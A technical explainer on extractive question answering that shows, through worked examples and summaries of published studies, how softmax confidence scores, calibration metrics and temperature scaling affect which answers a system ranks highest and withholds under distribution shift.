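# Why softmax confidence becomes an unreliable ranking signal for extractive question-answering models under distribution shift

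## How an extractive question-answering model picks an answer and scores it

Extractive question-answering systems answer a question by selecting a span of consecutive words from a given passage. They are usually neural networks, and they return the span with a score, typically between 0 and 1, computed by a function called softmax. Developers often treat this score as the model's confidence, showing users high-scoring answers and withholding low-scoring ones. This works only if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. They mostly do on questions that resemble the training data, but less dependably under distribution shift, when the test questions and passages differ in kind from those in the training data.

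One question in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, asks where Super Bowl 50, an American football final, took place. The accompanying Wikipedia paragraph places the game "at Levi's Stadium in the San Francisco Bay Area at Santa Clara, California". Hugging Face's lesson *Question answering* lists three reference answers: "Levi's Stadium", "Santa Clara, California", and the whole phrase from "Levi's" to "California". A model has to find one of these among thousands of possible spans in the paragraph.

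### From logits to a span

*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model of that name, gives the usual recipe. The question and the passage enter the network as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token $i$ the network produces a vector $T_i$ that represents the token in its context. Training for question answering adds two more vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the start logit of token $i$, a raw score for the proposal that the answer begins there, and $E \cdot T_i$ is its end logit. Softmax turns the start logits into probabilities:

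$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}$$

The end probabilities are computed the same way, and training raises the log probability of the correct start and end. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1 whatever the passage contains. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every start logit doesn't change them.

The score of a span from $i$ to $j$ is $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the legal span with the highest score. A legal span lies inside the passage and does not end before it starts. Most systems also cap its length. The Hugging Face lesson allows 30 tokens and, to save time, combines only the 20 best starts with the 20 best ends. *Neural Arabic Question Answering* (2019) lets the end fall at most 15 positions after the start. Many implementations multiply the start and end probabilities instead of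 adding the logits, which is how *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) describes the standard architecture. This selects the same span, because the logarithm of the product is the logit sum minus a constant for the passage.

With a passage of four tokens and some invented logits the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| Token | Start logit | Start probability | End logit | End probability |
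|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi's | 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Stadium | 0 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Santa | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.25 |

For the start logits, $e^3$ is about 20.1, $e^2$ is about 7.4, and the two $e^0$ terms are 1 each. They total 29.5, and dividing 20.1 by 29.5 gives the 0.68 for "Levi's". The span "Levi's Stadium" has a logit sum of 6 and a probability product of 0.46. "Santa Clara" has a sum of 4 and a product of 0.06, and the full four-token span has a sum of 5 and a product of 0.17. Starting at "Santa" and ending at "Stadium" also gives 5 and 0.17, but that pair is invalid because the end comes before the start. The model answers "Levi's Stadium" because it scores highest among the valid spans.

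Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers in the QA pipeline* works through the same steps on a real model. When asked which deep learning libraries back the company's Transformers software, the model selects the three correct names with a score of 0.978, the product of a start and an end probability. Hugging Face's *Interface* describes this score as "how likely that the answer is correct". That description is generous, because the product measures how far one start and one end stand out from the other positions in the same text, and no step checks the answer against anything else. In a second run in the same lesson, the passage is too long for the model, so the software splits it into two overlapping chunks and applies softmax to each separately. The first chunk does not contain the answer, yet its best span, a line of title text, still gets 0.339. The second chunk contains the answer and gets 0.971,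 so the scores rank the two chunks correctly in this case.

### One name, several scores

Researchers call this kind of confidence MaxProb, but papers compute it in different ways. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) assumes a probability distribution over all spans of the passage and takes the largest probability in it. The paper's definition does not specify how to compute that distribution from the start and end logits. Multiplying start and end probabilities does not quite produce one, because some of the probability goes to pairs whose end comes before their start. In the four-token example, the probabilities of the legal spans sum to only 0.79, and dividing by 0.79 raises the probability of "Levi's Stadium" from 0.46 to 0.58.

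*Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (Chen and Durrett, 2020) ranks BERT's answers by the sum of their start and end probabilities, which can be as high as 2. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) keeps the name MaxProb for the sum of the two raw logits, which is not a probability. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that first retrieve passages from Wikipedia, and applies softmax to a short list of candidate spans. One version uses the ten best spans from the top passage. The other uses a hundred spans from ten passages and includes a passage score in each span's logit sum.

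The choice of scoring rule hardly affects which span is picked within one passage. But deciding which answers to show means comparing answers to different questions, and the rules can rank those differently. Suppose a second question comes with a passage of five tokens, start logits of 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and end logits of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The best span is the first two tokens. Its start probability is 0.99 but its end probability is only 0.40, as might happen when it is obvious where a name begins but unclear how much of the following phrase belongs to it.

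| Rule | "Levi's Stadium" | Second answer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 6 | 7 | Second answer |
| Start probability plus end probability | 1.36 | 1.39 | Second answer |
| Start probability times end probability | 0.46 | 0.40 | "Levi's Stadium" |
| Probability over all legal spans | 0.58 | 0.40 | "Levi's Stadium" |
| Softmax over the three best spans | 0.67 | 0.58 | "Levi's Stadium" |

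Adding the start and end probabilities lets a high one make up for a low one, whereas multiplying them gives a low score if either is low. The logit sum differs from all the other scores because it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. Adding 5 to every start logit of the second passage raises the logit sum of its answer to 12 but leaves the other four numbers unchanged. Some developers keep this level deliberately. *Neural Arabic Question Answering*, for example, leaves its exponentials un-normalised so that scores from different documents are comparable. Whether the level is related to correctness has to be tested empirically.

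So a result about "MaxProb" in one paper may not carry over to another. Strictly, MaxProb is the softmax probability of the top answer, and the two sums are related scores. The ambiguity is likely to persist in practice. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Chapter 1 questions*, version 5.3.0 of Transformers no longer has the built-in question-answering function that returned the product. Extractive models still run, but developers now have to write the scoring step themselves or go back to an older version.

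### Answering some questions and withholding others

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Each threshold determines the system's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the answers at 0.8 and 0.4 are wrong. A threshold of 0.75 lets two answers through, so coverage is 40% and risk is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises coverage to 80% and, oddly, cuts risk to 25%. Normally risk grows with coverage. Here it falls because one wrong answer sits above two correct ones, which is a ranking error. Had that answer scored 0.5, a threshold of 0.55 would have given 60% coverage at no risk. The size of the numbers is beside the point: halve every confidence along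 with the threshold, and coverage and risk stay as they were. (Whether a confidence of 0.8 goes with being right 80% of the time is the separate matter of calibration.)

Two metrics are commonly used to score each answer. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If the model had answered "Santa Clara", exact match would be 0, because none of the three references is identical to that answer. Compared with the reference "Santa Clara, California", precision would be 1 and recall two thirds, so F1 would be 0.8. When a question has several references, the evaluation script uses the highest score.

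A reader would accept "Santa Clara", but it counts as an error under exact match, and if its confidence is high, it also looks like a ranking error. Kamath et al. and Zhang et al. judge answers by exact match, while Chen and Durrett plot average F1 against coverage, so what counts as a mistake differs slightly between these papers.

### Familiar data, other domains and edited passages

The three papers just named all train their reading model on SQuAD 1.1, which has about 88,000 training questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every question has an answer in its paragraph. In-domain data come from the same distribution as the training data, and for these models that means more SQuAD. The other datasets differ in their passages, their questions, or both:

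- NewsQA has long passages from news articles.
- TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with text from the web.
- SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from web searches.
- HotpotQA has short Wikipedia passages and questions that require combining several facts.
- Natural Questions has questions that people typed into Google, with Wikipedia passages.
- BioASQ covers biomedicine.
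- TextbookQA draws on school science textbooks.
- SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer, though it contains something that looks like an answer.

Which datasets are out-of-domain depends on the training set. Si and colleagues train on Natural Questions, so SQuAD is out-of-domain in their experiments. Out-of-domain datasets also differ in how far they are from the training data. Chen and Durrett excluded HotpotQA because they considered it too far from SQuAD to be a realistic target, whereas Kamath and colleagues included its harder questions, so the two papers' averages over "out-of-domain data" cover different degrees of shift.

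When the domain changes, the questions come from a different source but aren't meant to mislead the model. An adversarial modification is an edit to a familiar example that is meant to make the model fail without changing the correct answer. AddSent, a modified SQuAD test set, ends the passage with an extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The rest of the passage is ordinary SQuAD text. A confidence score therefore has to stay reliable on material that is unfamiliar throughout when the domain is new, while on AddSent it has to drop because of a single sentence that looks like a good match.

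### What a low score could mean

A low score might indicate at least three problems: the answer is likely to be wrong, the question is unanswerable from the passage, or the input is unlike the training data. Selective prediction is concerned with the likelihood of error, and Kamath and colleagues tested how well the other two serve as proxies for it.

Models usually handle unanswerable questions with a separate mechanism. For SQuAD 2.0, *BERT* treats "no answer" as one more candidate span, located at the marker token that opens the input, and the model answers only if its best real span outscores that candidate by a margin tuned on development data. MaxProb from a model not trained on unanswerable questions is a poor substitute. Kamath and colleagues declared a question unanswerable whenever MaxProb fell below a threshold. With the best-performing threshold, exact match on 4,000 SQuAD 2.0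 questions was 53.1%, against 48.9% for a baseline that always gives the majority verdict. Training on unanswerable questions also did not help the model rank its answers under a change of domain. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, where lower is better, was 20.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 20.5 after training on SQuAD 1.1.

Unfamiliarity is a more plausible stand-in for error, since models do make more mistakes on unfamiliar data. To test it, Kamath and colleagues trained a detector to tell SQuAD examples from examples of another dataset, and used its estimate that an input came from SQuAD as the confidence score. The test sets were half SQuAD and half a dataset that the detector had not seen. The system could answer 38% of the questions at 80% accuracy using the detector's score, compared with 48% using MaxProb. The detector did worse because the SQuAD-trained model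 is often right on other datasets too. Its exact match was 81% on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the five other datasets, and 18% on the fifth, SearchQA. Withholding answers to unfamiliar questions loses those correct answers, and it cannot catch the 19% of SQuAD answers that are wrong.

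## Being well calibrated and ranking answers well are different properties

Selective prediction needs only a good ranking, but researchers often judge confidence scores by their calibration. A score can rank answers perfectly despite poor calibration, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

### Both properties measured on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk for a system that shows that answer and all those above it.

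| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 10% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Correct | 20% | 0 |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 30% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | Correct | 40% | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | Correct | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 60% | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | Correct | 70% | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 80% | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | Correct | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | Wrong | 100% | 0.40 |

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ is correct. Ten answers with ten different scores cannot show this directly, so the usual metric, expected calibration error (ECE), first sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

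$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. With five bins of width 0.2, the top bin holds three answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which two are correct, so its gap is 0.23. The next bin has an average confidence of 0.70 and both its answers are correct, so its gap is 0.30. Weighting all five gaps by the size of their bins gives an ECE of 0.18. This value depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin for all ten answers would give an ECE of 0.01, because the overconfidence at the top cancels the underconfidence below it, leaving an average confidence of 0.59 against an accuracy of 0.60.

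AUROC measures only ranking. Six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The other seven pairs are ranking errors. A tie would count as half a correctly ranked pair.

Risk-coverage AUC is the average of the last column, 0.25. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) uses this metric to compare confidence scores on 17 language datasets, some of them for extractive question answering. The metric depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Even a perfect order of these ten answers would give 0.11, because full coverage includes the four wrong ones, and a random order would give 0.40 on average. Subtracting the perfect value leaves the excess risk-coverage AUC, here 0.14. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*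 (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) normalises this excess by dividing it by the excess for a random order. The result is 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a random one, and 0.48 for these ten answers.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the measure closest to the decision a developer has to make. If at least 80% of the displayed answers must be correct, the system can show five of the ten, while a perfect ranking would let it show seven. We use the largest coverage that meets the target because accuracy can dip and recover, as it does here after the third answer.

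The same ten answers can be scored in two other ways. The first gives every answer 0.60, the model's accuracy. The second gives the six correct answers scores from 0.10 down to 0.05 and the four wrong answers scores from 0.04 down to 0.01.

| Metric | Original scores | 0.60 for every answer | 0.10 to 0.01, correct answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.55 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
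| Risk-coverage AUC (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy (higher is better) | 50% | 0% | 70% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose which answers to accept, because any threshold accepts all of them or none. The tiny scores are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.045 separates every right answer from every wrong one.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, make the same point with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's 0.6 predictions never loses. Yet A has the better ECE, at 0 against 0.40. It also has the better risk-coverage AUC, at 0.05 against about 0.23,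 because it makes so few errors. B has a perfect AUROC of 1, while A has 0.5. Whether B is the better model depends on how many predictions the investor needs, which is a reason to report accuracy or coverage alongside AUROC.

Distribution shift can also damage calibration without changing the ranking. Suppose wrong answers become four times as common relative to correct ones in a new domain, while the scores in each group stay the same. In the example, this means counting each of the four wrong answers four times. Accuracy falls from 60% to 27% and ECE rises from 0.18 to 0.30, but AUROC stays at 0.71. A high calibration error on out-of-domain questions may therefore mean only that the model makes more mistakes there, not that MaxProb has stopped ranking its answers.

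### Why the true chance of correctness gives the best order

Let $\eta_i$ be the true probability that answer $i$ is correct, given its question and passage. If a system shows a set $A$ of $n$ answers, its expected risk is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} \eta_i .$$

Suppose $A$ includes an answer with $\eta = 0.4$ and leaves out one with $\eta = 0.7$. Swapping them raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.3 and leaves coverage the same. Such swaps remain possible until $A$ consists of the $n$ answers with the largest $\eta$, so no other set of that size has a lower expected risk. The best set of $n+1$ answers is the best set of $n$ plus the answer with the next-largest $\eta$. Ranking answers in descending order of $\eta$ is therefore optimal at every coverage and gives the lowest expected risk-coverage AUC.

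The proof uses only the order of the $\eta$ values, so a score equal to $\eta/10$ or $\eta^2$ would rank the answers equally well, although neither is calibrated. The optimal order can still place some wrong answers above correct ones. If ten answers each have a 60% chance of being correct, about four will be wrong, and we can't identify them using any score computed from the question and passage.

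Calibration does guarantee the best order if the confidence for each input equals $\eta$ for that input. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call this strong calibration in *Knowing When to Answer*, a study of question answering about video and sound. Weak calibration requires only that, among answers with the same confidence, the fraction that are correct equals that confidence. The constant 0.60 is weakly calibrated. ECE tests only for weak calibration, and only roughly, because it averages within bins.

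Ranking answers by MaxProb would be optimal if softmax gave the true probability of every candidate and each input had exactly one correct label, a result that Cattelan and Silva trace to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In extractive question answering, several spans can be acceptable, as with the three reference answers to the Super Bowl question, so even ideal span probabilities do not guarantee an ideal ranking under exact match. A model that perfectly predicted how often annotators choose each of those three answers might assign them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its MaxProb would be only 0.4, although all three count as correct. Its answer would therefore rank below an answer to another question that had a single acceptable span and a 50% chance of being right.

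### What temperature scaling does to the order

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before softmax. Developers fit $T$ on held-out labelled examples, usually by maximising the likelihood of the correct answers. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 sharpens them.

Tran and colleagues leave temperature scaling out of their comparison on the ground that it "preserves the relative confidence ranking". Within one question this is right. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the candidates in order, so the model returns the same span. Selective prediction, however, compares the top answers of different questions. If rival $j$ has a logit $d_j$ below that of the top answer, then

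$$\text{MaxProb} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} .$$

When each top answer has only one rival, MaxProb depends only on the logit gap between the two and rises with that gap at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the questions are ranked. With more rivals, MaxProb depends on a sum of terms that change at different rates as the temperature changes. For example, the top answer to question A might have one rival, 1 logit below it, while the top answer to question B has ten rivals, each 3 logits below it.

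| Temperature | MaxProb for A | MaxProb for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 | A |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | A |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | B |

At temperature 1, the rivals add $e^{-1} = 0.37$ to the denominator for A and $10e^{-3} = 0.50$ for B, so A ranks higher. At 0.5, they add $e^{-2} = 0.14$ and $10e^{-6} = 0.02$, so B ranks higher. Lowering the temperature makes distant rivals negligible, however many there are, and as it approaches zero, MaxProb orders the questions by the gap between the best and second-best logits. Raising the temperature gives the number of rivals more weight, until MaxProb approaches one divided by the number of candidates. If the softmax runs over all positions or spans in a passage, this ranks answers from shorter passages higher. We can't tell from the formula whether A or B is more likely to be correct, so changing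 their order can improve or worsen the ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, derive the same formula and give a three-candidate example in which two inputs swap ranks between temperatures 1 and 3. They expect such swaps to be very rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. But this does not seem to be enough to make swaps rare. A and B tie only at temperature 0.87, yet their order at every temperature above it is the reverse of their order below it. A pair swaps whenever its tie falls between 1 and the fitted temperature, and how often that happens in practice has to be measured.

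Recalibration preserves the ranking of answers if it applies the same strictly increasing function to every confidence score. Every threshold on the old scores then has an equivalent on the new ones, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. Temperature scaling can change the ranking because it acts on the logits, and the new MaxProb is not a function of the old MaxProb alone.

### How much the ranking changes in practice

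The largest set of measurements comes from Galil and colleagues, who tested 523 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, where models choose among a thousand labels. Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of them. AUROC tended to improve in models given a temperature below 1 and to get worse in those given a temperature above 1.

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, tuning the temperature either for likelihood or directly for risk-coverage AUC. They fitted the temperature on 5,000 images and measured the result on 45,000 others. The table gives the normalised risk-coverage AUC for two of the models.

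| Classifier | MaxProb | Temperature tuned for likelihood | Temperature tuned for risk-coverage AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is very accurate, but its MaxProb ranks answers unusually badly. Fitting a single temperature after training removed more than half of its normalised error, so temperature scaling can affect ranking. For VGG16, an older and less accurate model, it has practically no effect on ranking. The difference between the last two columns matters because the temperature that best fits the probabilities may be far from the one that best orders the answers.

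Some of the benefit of tuning the temperature for ranking remained when the test images changed. Cattelan and Silva tested ResNet-50, which has 80.8% accuracy on clean images, and measured its coverage on corrupted images, meaning the share it could answer while keeping that accuracy. At the second of five corruption levels, its accuracy on all images was 58.9%. Coverage was 52.3% with MaxProb and rose to 55.9% with a temperature tuned for ranking on clean images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, coverage was 76.2% with or without tuning.

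These results explain why temperature scaling might reorder a reading model's answers, but we can't infer from them by how much. A passage contains many candidate answers, much as ImageNet has many classes, and the number of candidates can vary from question to question. On the other hand, the large gains came from sharpening underconfident classifiers. Reading models tend to be overconfident in a new domain and so need a temperature above 1, and Galil and colleagues saw AUROC fall more often with temperatures above 1 than below it.

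### Lower calibration error on unfamiliar questions

Si and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a BERT-based reader trained on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and three others. They chose the temperature on held-out Natural Questions examples by minimising ECE rather than maximising likelihood, because a list of candidate spans may contain several correct answers or none. They measured confidence with the version of MaxProb that uses a hundred candidate spans. Figures below are percentages, and arrows show the change from before scaling to after.

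| Test data | Exact match | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9 | 27.1 → 4.0 | 43.6 → 42.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 25.4 → 6.4 | 45.1 → 44.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9 | 41.0 → 12.5 | 45.7 → 45.5 |
| SQuAD | 12.4 | 41.7 → 12.4 | 39.5 → 39.7 |

On HotpotQA, temperature scaling removed more than two thirds of the calibration error, largely by pulling the scores towards the low overall accuracy. Afterwards every confidence lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with correct and wrong answers mixed in the same bins. A second comparison, whose figures for the same method differ slightly, included a baseline that gave every HotpotQA answer the same confidence, equal to the reader's accuracy on the Natural Questions development set. This constant cannot distinguish between any two answers, yet it had the best ECE in the comparison, 11.3 against 13.7 for temperature scaling.

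Si and colleagues proposed MacroCE, the macro-average calibration error, as a remedy. For each correct answer the error is 1 minus its confidence, and for each wrong answer it is the confidence itself. MacroCE averages the errors within each group and then takes the mean of the two averages, so the less common kind of answer counts as much as the other. The definition simplifies to

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\bar{c}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

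where $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence of each group. Any constant score gets 0.5. The reader's 45.7% on HotpotQA means that its correct answers were on average only about 9 percentage points more confident than its wrong ones, and temperature scaling hardly changed that difference. On SQuAD the difference was about 21 points, larger than on Natural Questions, although the reader got far fewer SQuAD answers right.

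MacroCE suits selective prediction better than ECE does, but it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. The original scores of the ten answers have a MacroCE of 0.39, and halving them all raises it to 0.45 without changing the order. The tiny scores from 0.10 to 0.01 rank the answers perfectly but get 0.475, which is worse than the original scores with their seven ranking errors. The flat MacroCE on HotpotQA therefore does not prove that temperature scaling left the ranking unchanged. With a hundred candidates per question, the order may well have changed, and if the scores also moved closer together, that could have hidden an improvement. AUROC for the same answers would show whether the ranking improved.

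Calibrated confidence scores can also help people judge answers. In a small study by Si and colleagues, annotators judged whether 100 of the model's answers to Natural Questions were correct. The F1 of their judgements was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the raw confidence and 0.54 with confidence after temperature scaling. A person who sees 0.93 next to a wrong answer may trust it, even if most correct answers score higher. A system with a threshold tuned on similar data doesn't have this problem.

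### How far real scores fall short of a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot compare a model's accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect order, which places every correct answer before every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the perfect order has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. In the example of ten answers, the perfect accuracy at 50% coverage is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.80, so the gap is 0.20. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess risk-coverage AUC.

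The authors derive an upper bound on the gap as a sum of five terms:

- noise in the task itself, such as ambiguous inputs whose correct label nobody could predict
- the limited capacity of the model
- ranking error
- chance variation in a finite test set
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift

The ranking term at coverage $c$ is the average $\eta$ of the best possible selection of that size minus the average $\eta$ of the answers the score selects. It is zero if the score orders answers by their true chance of being correct, even when a gap to the perfect order remains. The five terms overlap, as the authors acknowledge, because a larger model often ranks better too. Distribution shift has its own term but does part of its damage by worsening the ranking. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of possible causes than as an exact measure of how much each one contributes.

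Most of the experiments use images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered ECE for three networks but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, reduced the gap most. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. This holds for strictly increasing corrections and for the networks in these experiments, though EfficientNet-V2-XL shows that adjusting the temperature can sometimes improve ranking considerably.

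Rabanser and Papernot also detect ranking error by training a small second network on the first network's internal features to predict its mistakes. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the first network's confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence leaves out. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew considerably during training when the confidence was MaxProb, with or without temperature scaling. It stayed near zero when the confidence came from averaging five networks.

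In a small test of Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, Rabanser and Papernot again found that temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not narrow the gap. The excess risk-coverage AUC was 0.107 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. It was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, as judged by agreement between people and language models. Much of a gap can therefore come from questions on which errors are hard to predict, and a better confidence score would not necessarily remove it.

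Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened under distribution shift, both on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report more detailed figures, also from images, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures, to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures did not improve calibration on the degraded ones. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, ECE under level-3 cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

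Abstaining also stopped helping. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the least confident 10% of predictions and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The gain shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, and for some encoders it turned slightly negative. Part of the decline occurred because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. Average accuracy was 0.84 on clean pictures, where withholding only wrong predictions could raise it by 9 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud it was 0.15, and withholding only wrong predictions would add less than 2 points.

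The excess risk-coverage AUC gives better evidence that the ranking itself deteriorated. It rose from 0.038 on clean pictures to 0.187 under level-3 cloud and 0.201 under level-5. These values also depend on accuracy, but Cattelan and Silva's normalisation largely corrects for that. Applying it to the average figures gives roughly 0.26 on clean pictures, 0.51 at level 3 and 0.71 at level 5. A random order would score 1, so by this estimate the confidence scores still carried some information about which predictions were right, even where withholding a tenth of the predictions brought no benefit.

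## Why the softmax score can stay high when the answer is wrong

A wrong answer can get a high MaxProb because of what softmax computes and what the model has learned. The properties of softmax hold mathematically for every model that uses it. A short proof relates the trained score to correctness, but only on data like the training data. How models behave on other data has to be tested by experiment, and part of the usual explanation is still a hypothesis.

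### Softmax drops the level of the logits

If a passage has two candidate answers with logits 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88. If the logits in another passage are 12 and 10, the first candidate also gets 0.88, because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels. MaxProb depends only on the difference of 2, so it is the same for both passages even if one supports its top answer well and the other supports no answer.

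Using the raw logits as the confidence score would preserve their overall level, which softmax discards, but training gives that level no fixed meaning. The gradient of the log loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the candidate's softmax probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for the others. The $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to 0, and the loss gives no direct signal to raise or lower all the logits together.

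In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) ran a SQuAD reader separately on several paragraphs of the same Wikipedia article and kept the span with the highest sum of start and end logits. When asked who Warsz was, the reader found the right answer, "nobleman", in one paragraph, but it gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" in a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw. F1 began to fall once they ran the reader on more than two paragraphs.

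Clark and Gardner suggest two causes. The model was trained on one paragraph at a time, so it could give every span in one paragraph a higher logit than every span in another without being penalized. Every training paragraph also contained an answer, so the model could learn strategies that work only when an answer is present, such as picking any phrase of the right type.

Their most effective remedy, shared normalisation, addresses both. Training includes paragraphs without an answer, and a single softmax covers all the paragraphs sampled for a question:

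$$P(\text{start at token } a \text{ of paragraph } p) = \frac{e^{s_{ap}}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the start logit of token $i$ in paragraph $j$. Adding a constant to one paragraph's logits now changes the loss, so training makes the logits of different paragraphs comparable. This reader reached an F1 of 72.4 with 15 paragraphs per question, and it was the only version whose F1 did not fall with many paragraphs. It lost only about half a point on the standard single-paragraph task. Two other versions were also trained on paragraphs without answers but, according to Clark and Gardner, did not fix the free constant. They helped less, which fits the first explanation, although the versions differed in other ways too.

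Applying softmax to each passage separately doesn't make scores easier to compare across passages. In *Multi-passage BERT*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019) tested BERT readers on SQuAD questions with passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia. With a separate softmax for each passage, F1 fell markedly as the number of passages grew. With one softmax over all the passages, F1 rose and then levelled off at about ten passages. In the full systems, which also weighted each answer by a score for its passage, the shared softmax raised F1 from 52.5 to 59.0.

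Both experiments compare answers to the same question, but selective prediction requires comparing answers to different questions. Shared normalisation does not make those answers comparable. It prevents a constant from being added to one paragraph's logits without changing the probabilities, but a constant can still be added to the logits of all the paragraphs for one question without changing them.

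Some recent work nevertheless treats the level of the logits as a measure of what a model knows. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's logits grow as it meets similar cases in training. Seeing a question three times or 3,000 times could then produce the same probabilities but different logits. To explain why the level would be meaningful, the paper rewrites the log loss as a sum of terms, some of which restrain the size of the logits. But the terms still add up to the original loss, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. The level may still carry information in a particular model, because all the logits depend on the same weights.

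### More rivals lower the score

As the comparison of temperatures showed, MaxProb also depends on the number of rivals. At temperature 1, if the top answer leads each of $N$ equal rivals by $d$ logits, the formula for MaxProb reduces to

$$\text{MaxProb} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-d}} .$$

The table shows the result for a lead of 6, and the lead that would be needed to keep MaxProb at 0.80.

| Number of rivals | MaxProb with a lead of 6 | Lead needed for 0.80 |
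|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 10.6 |

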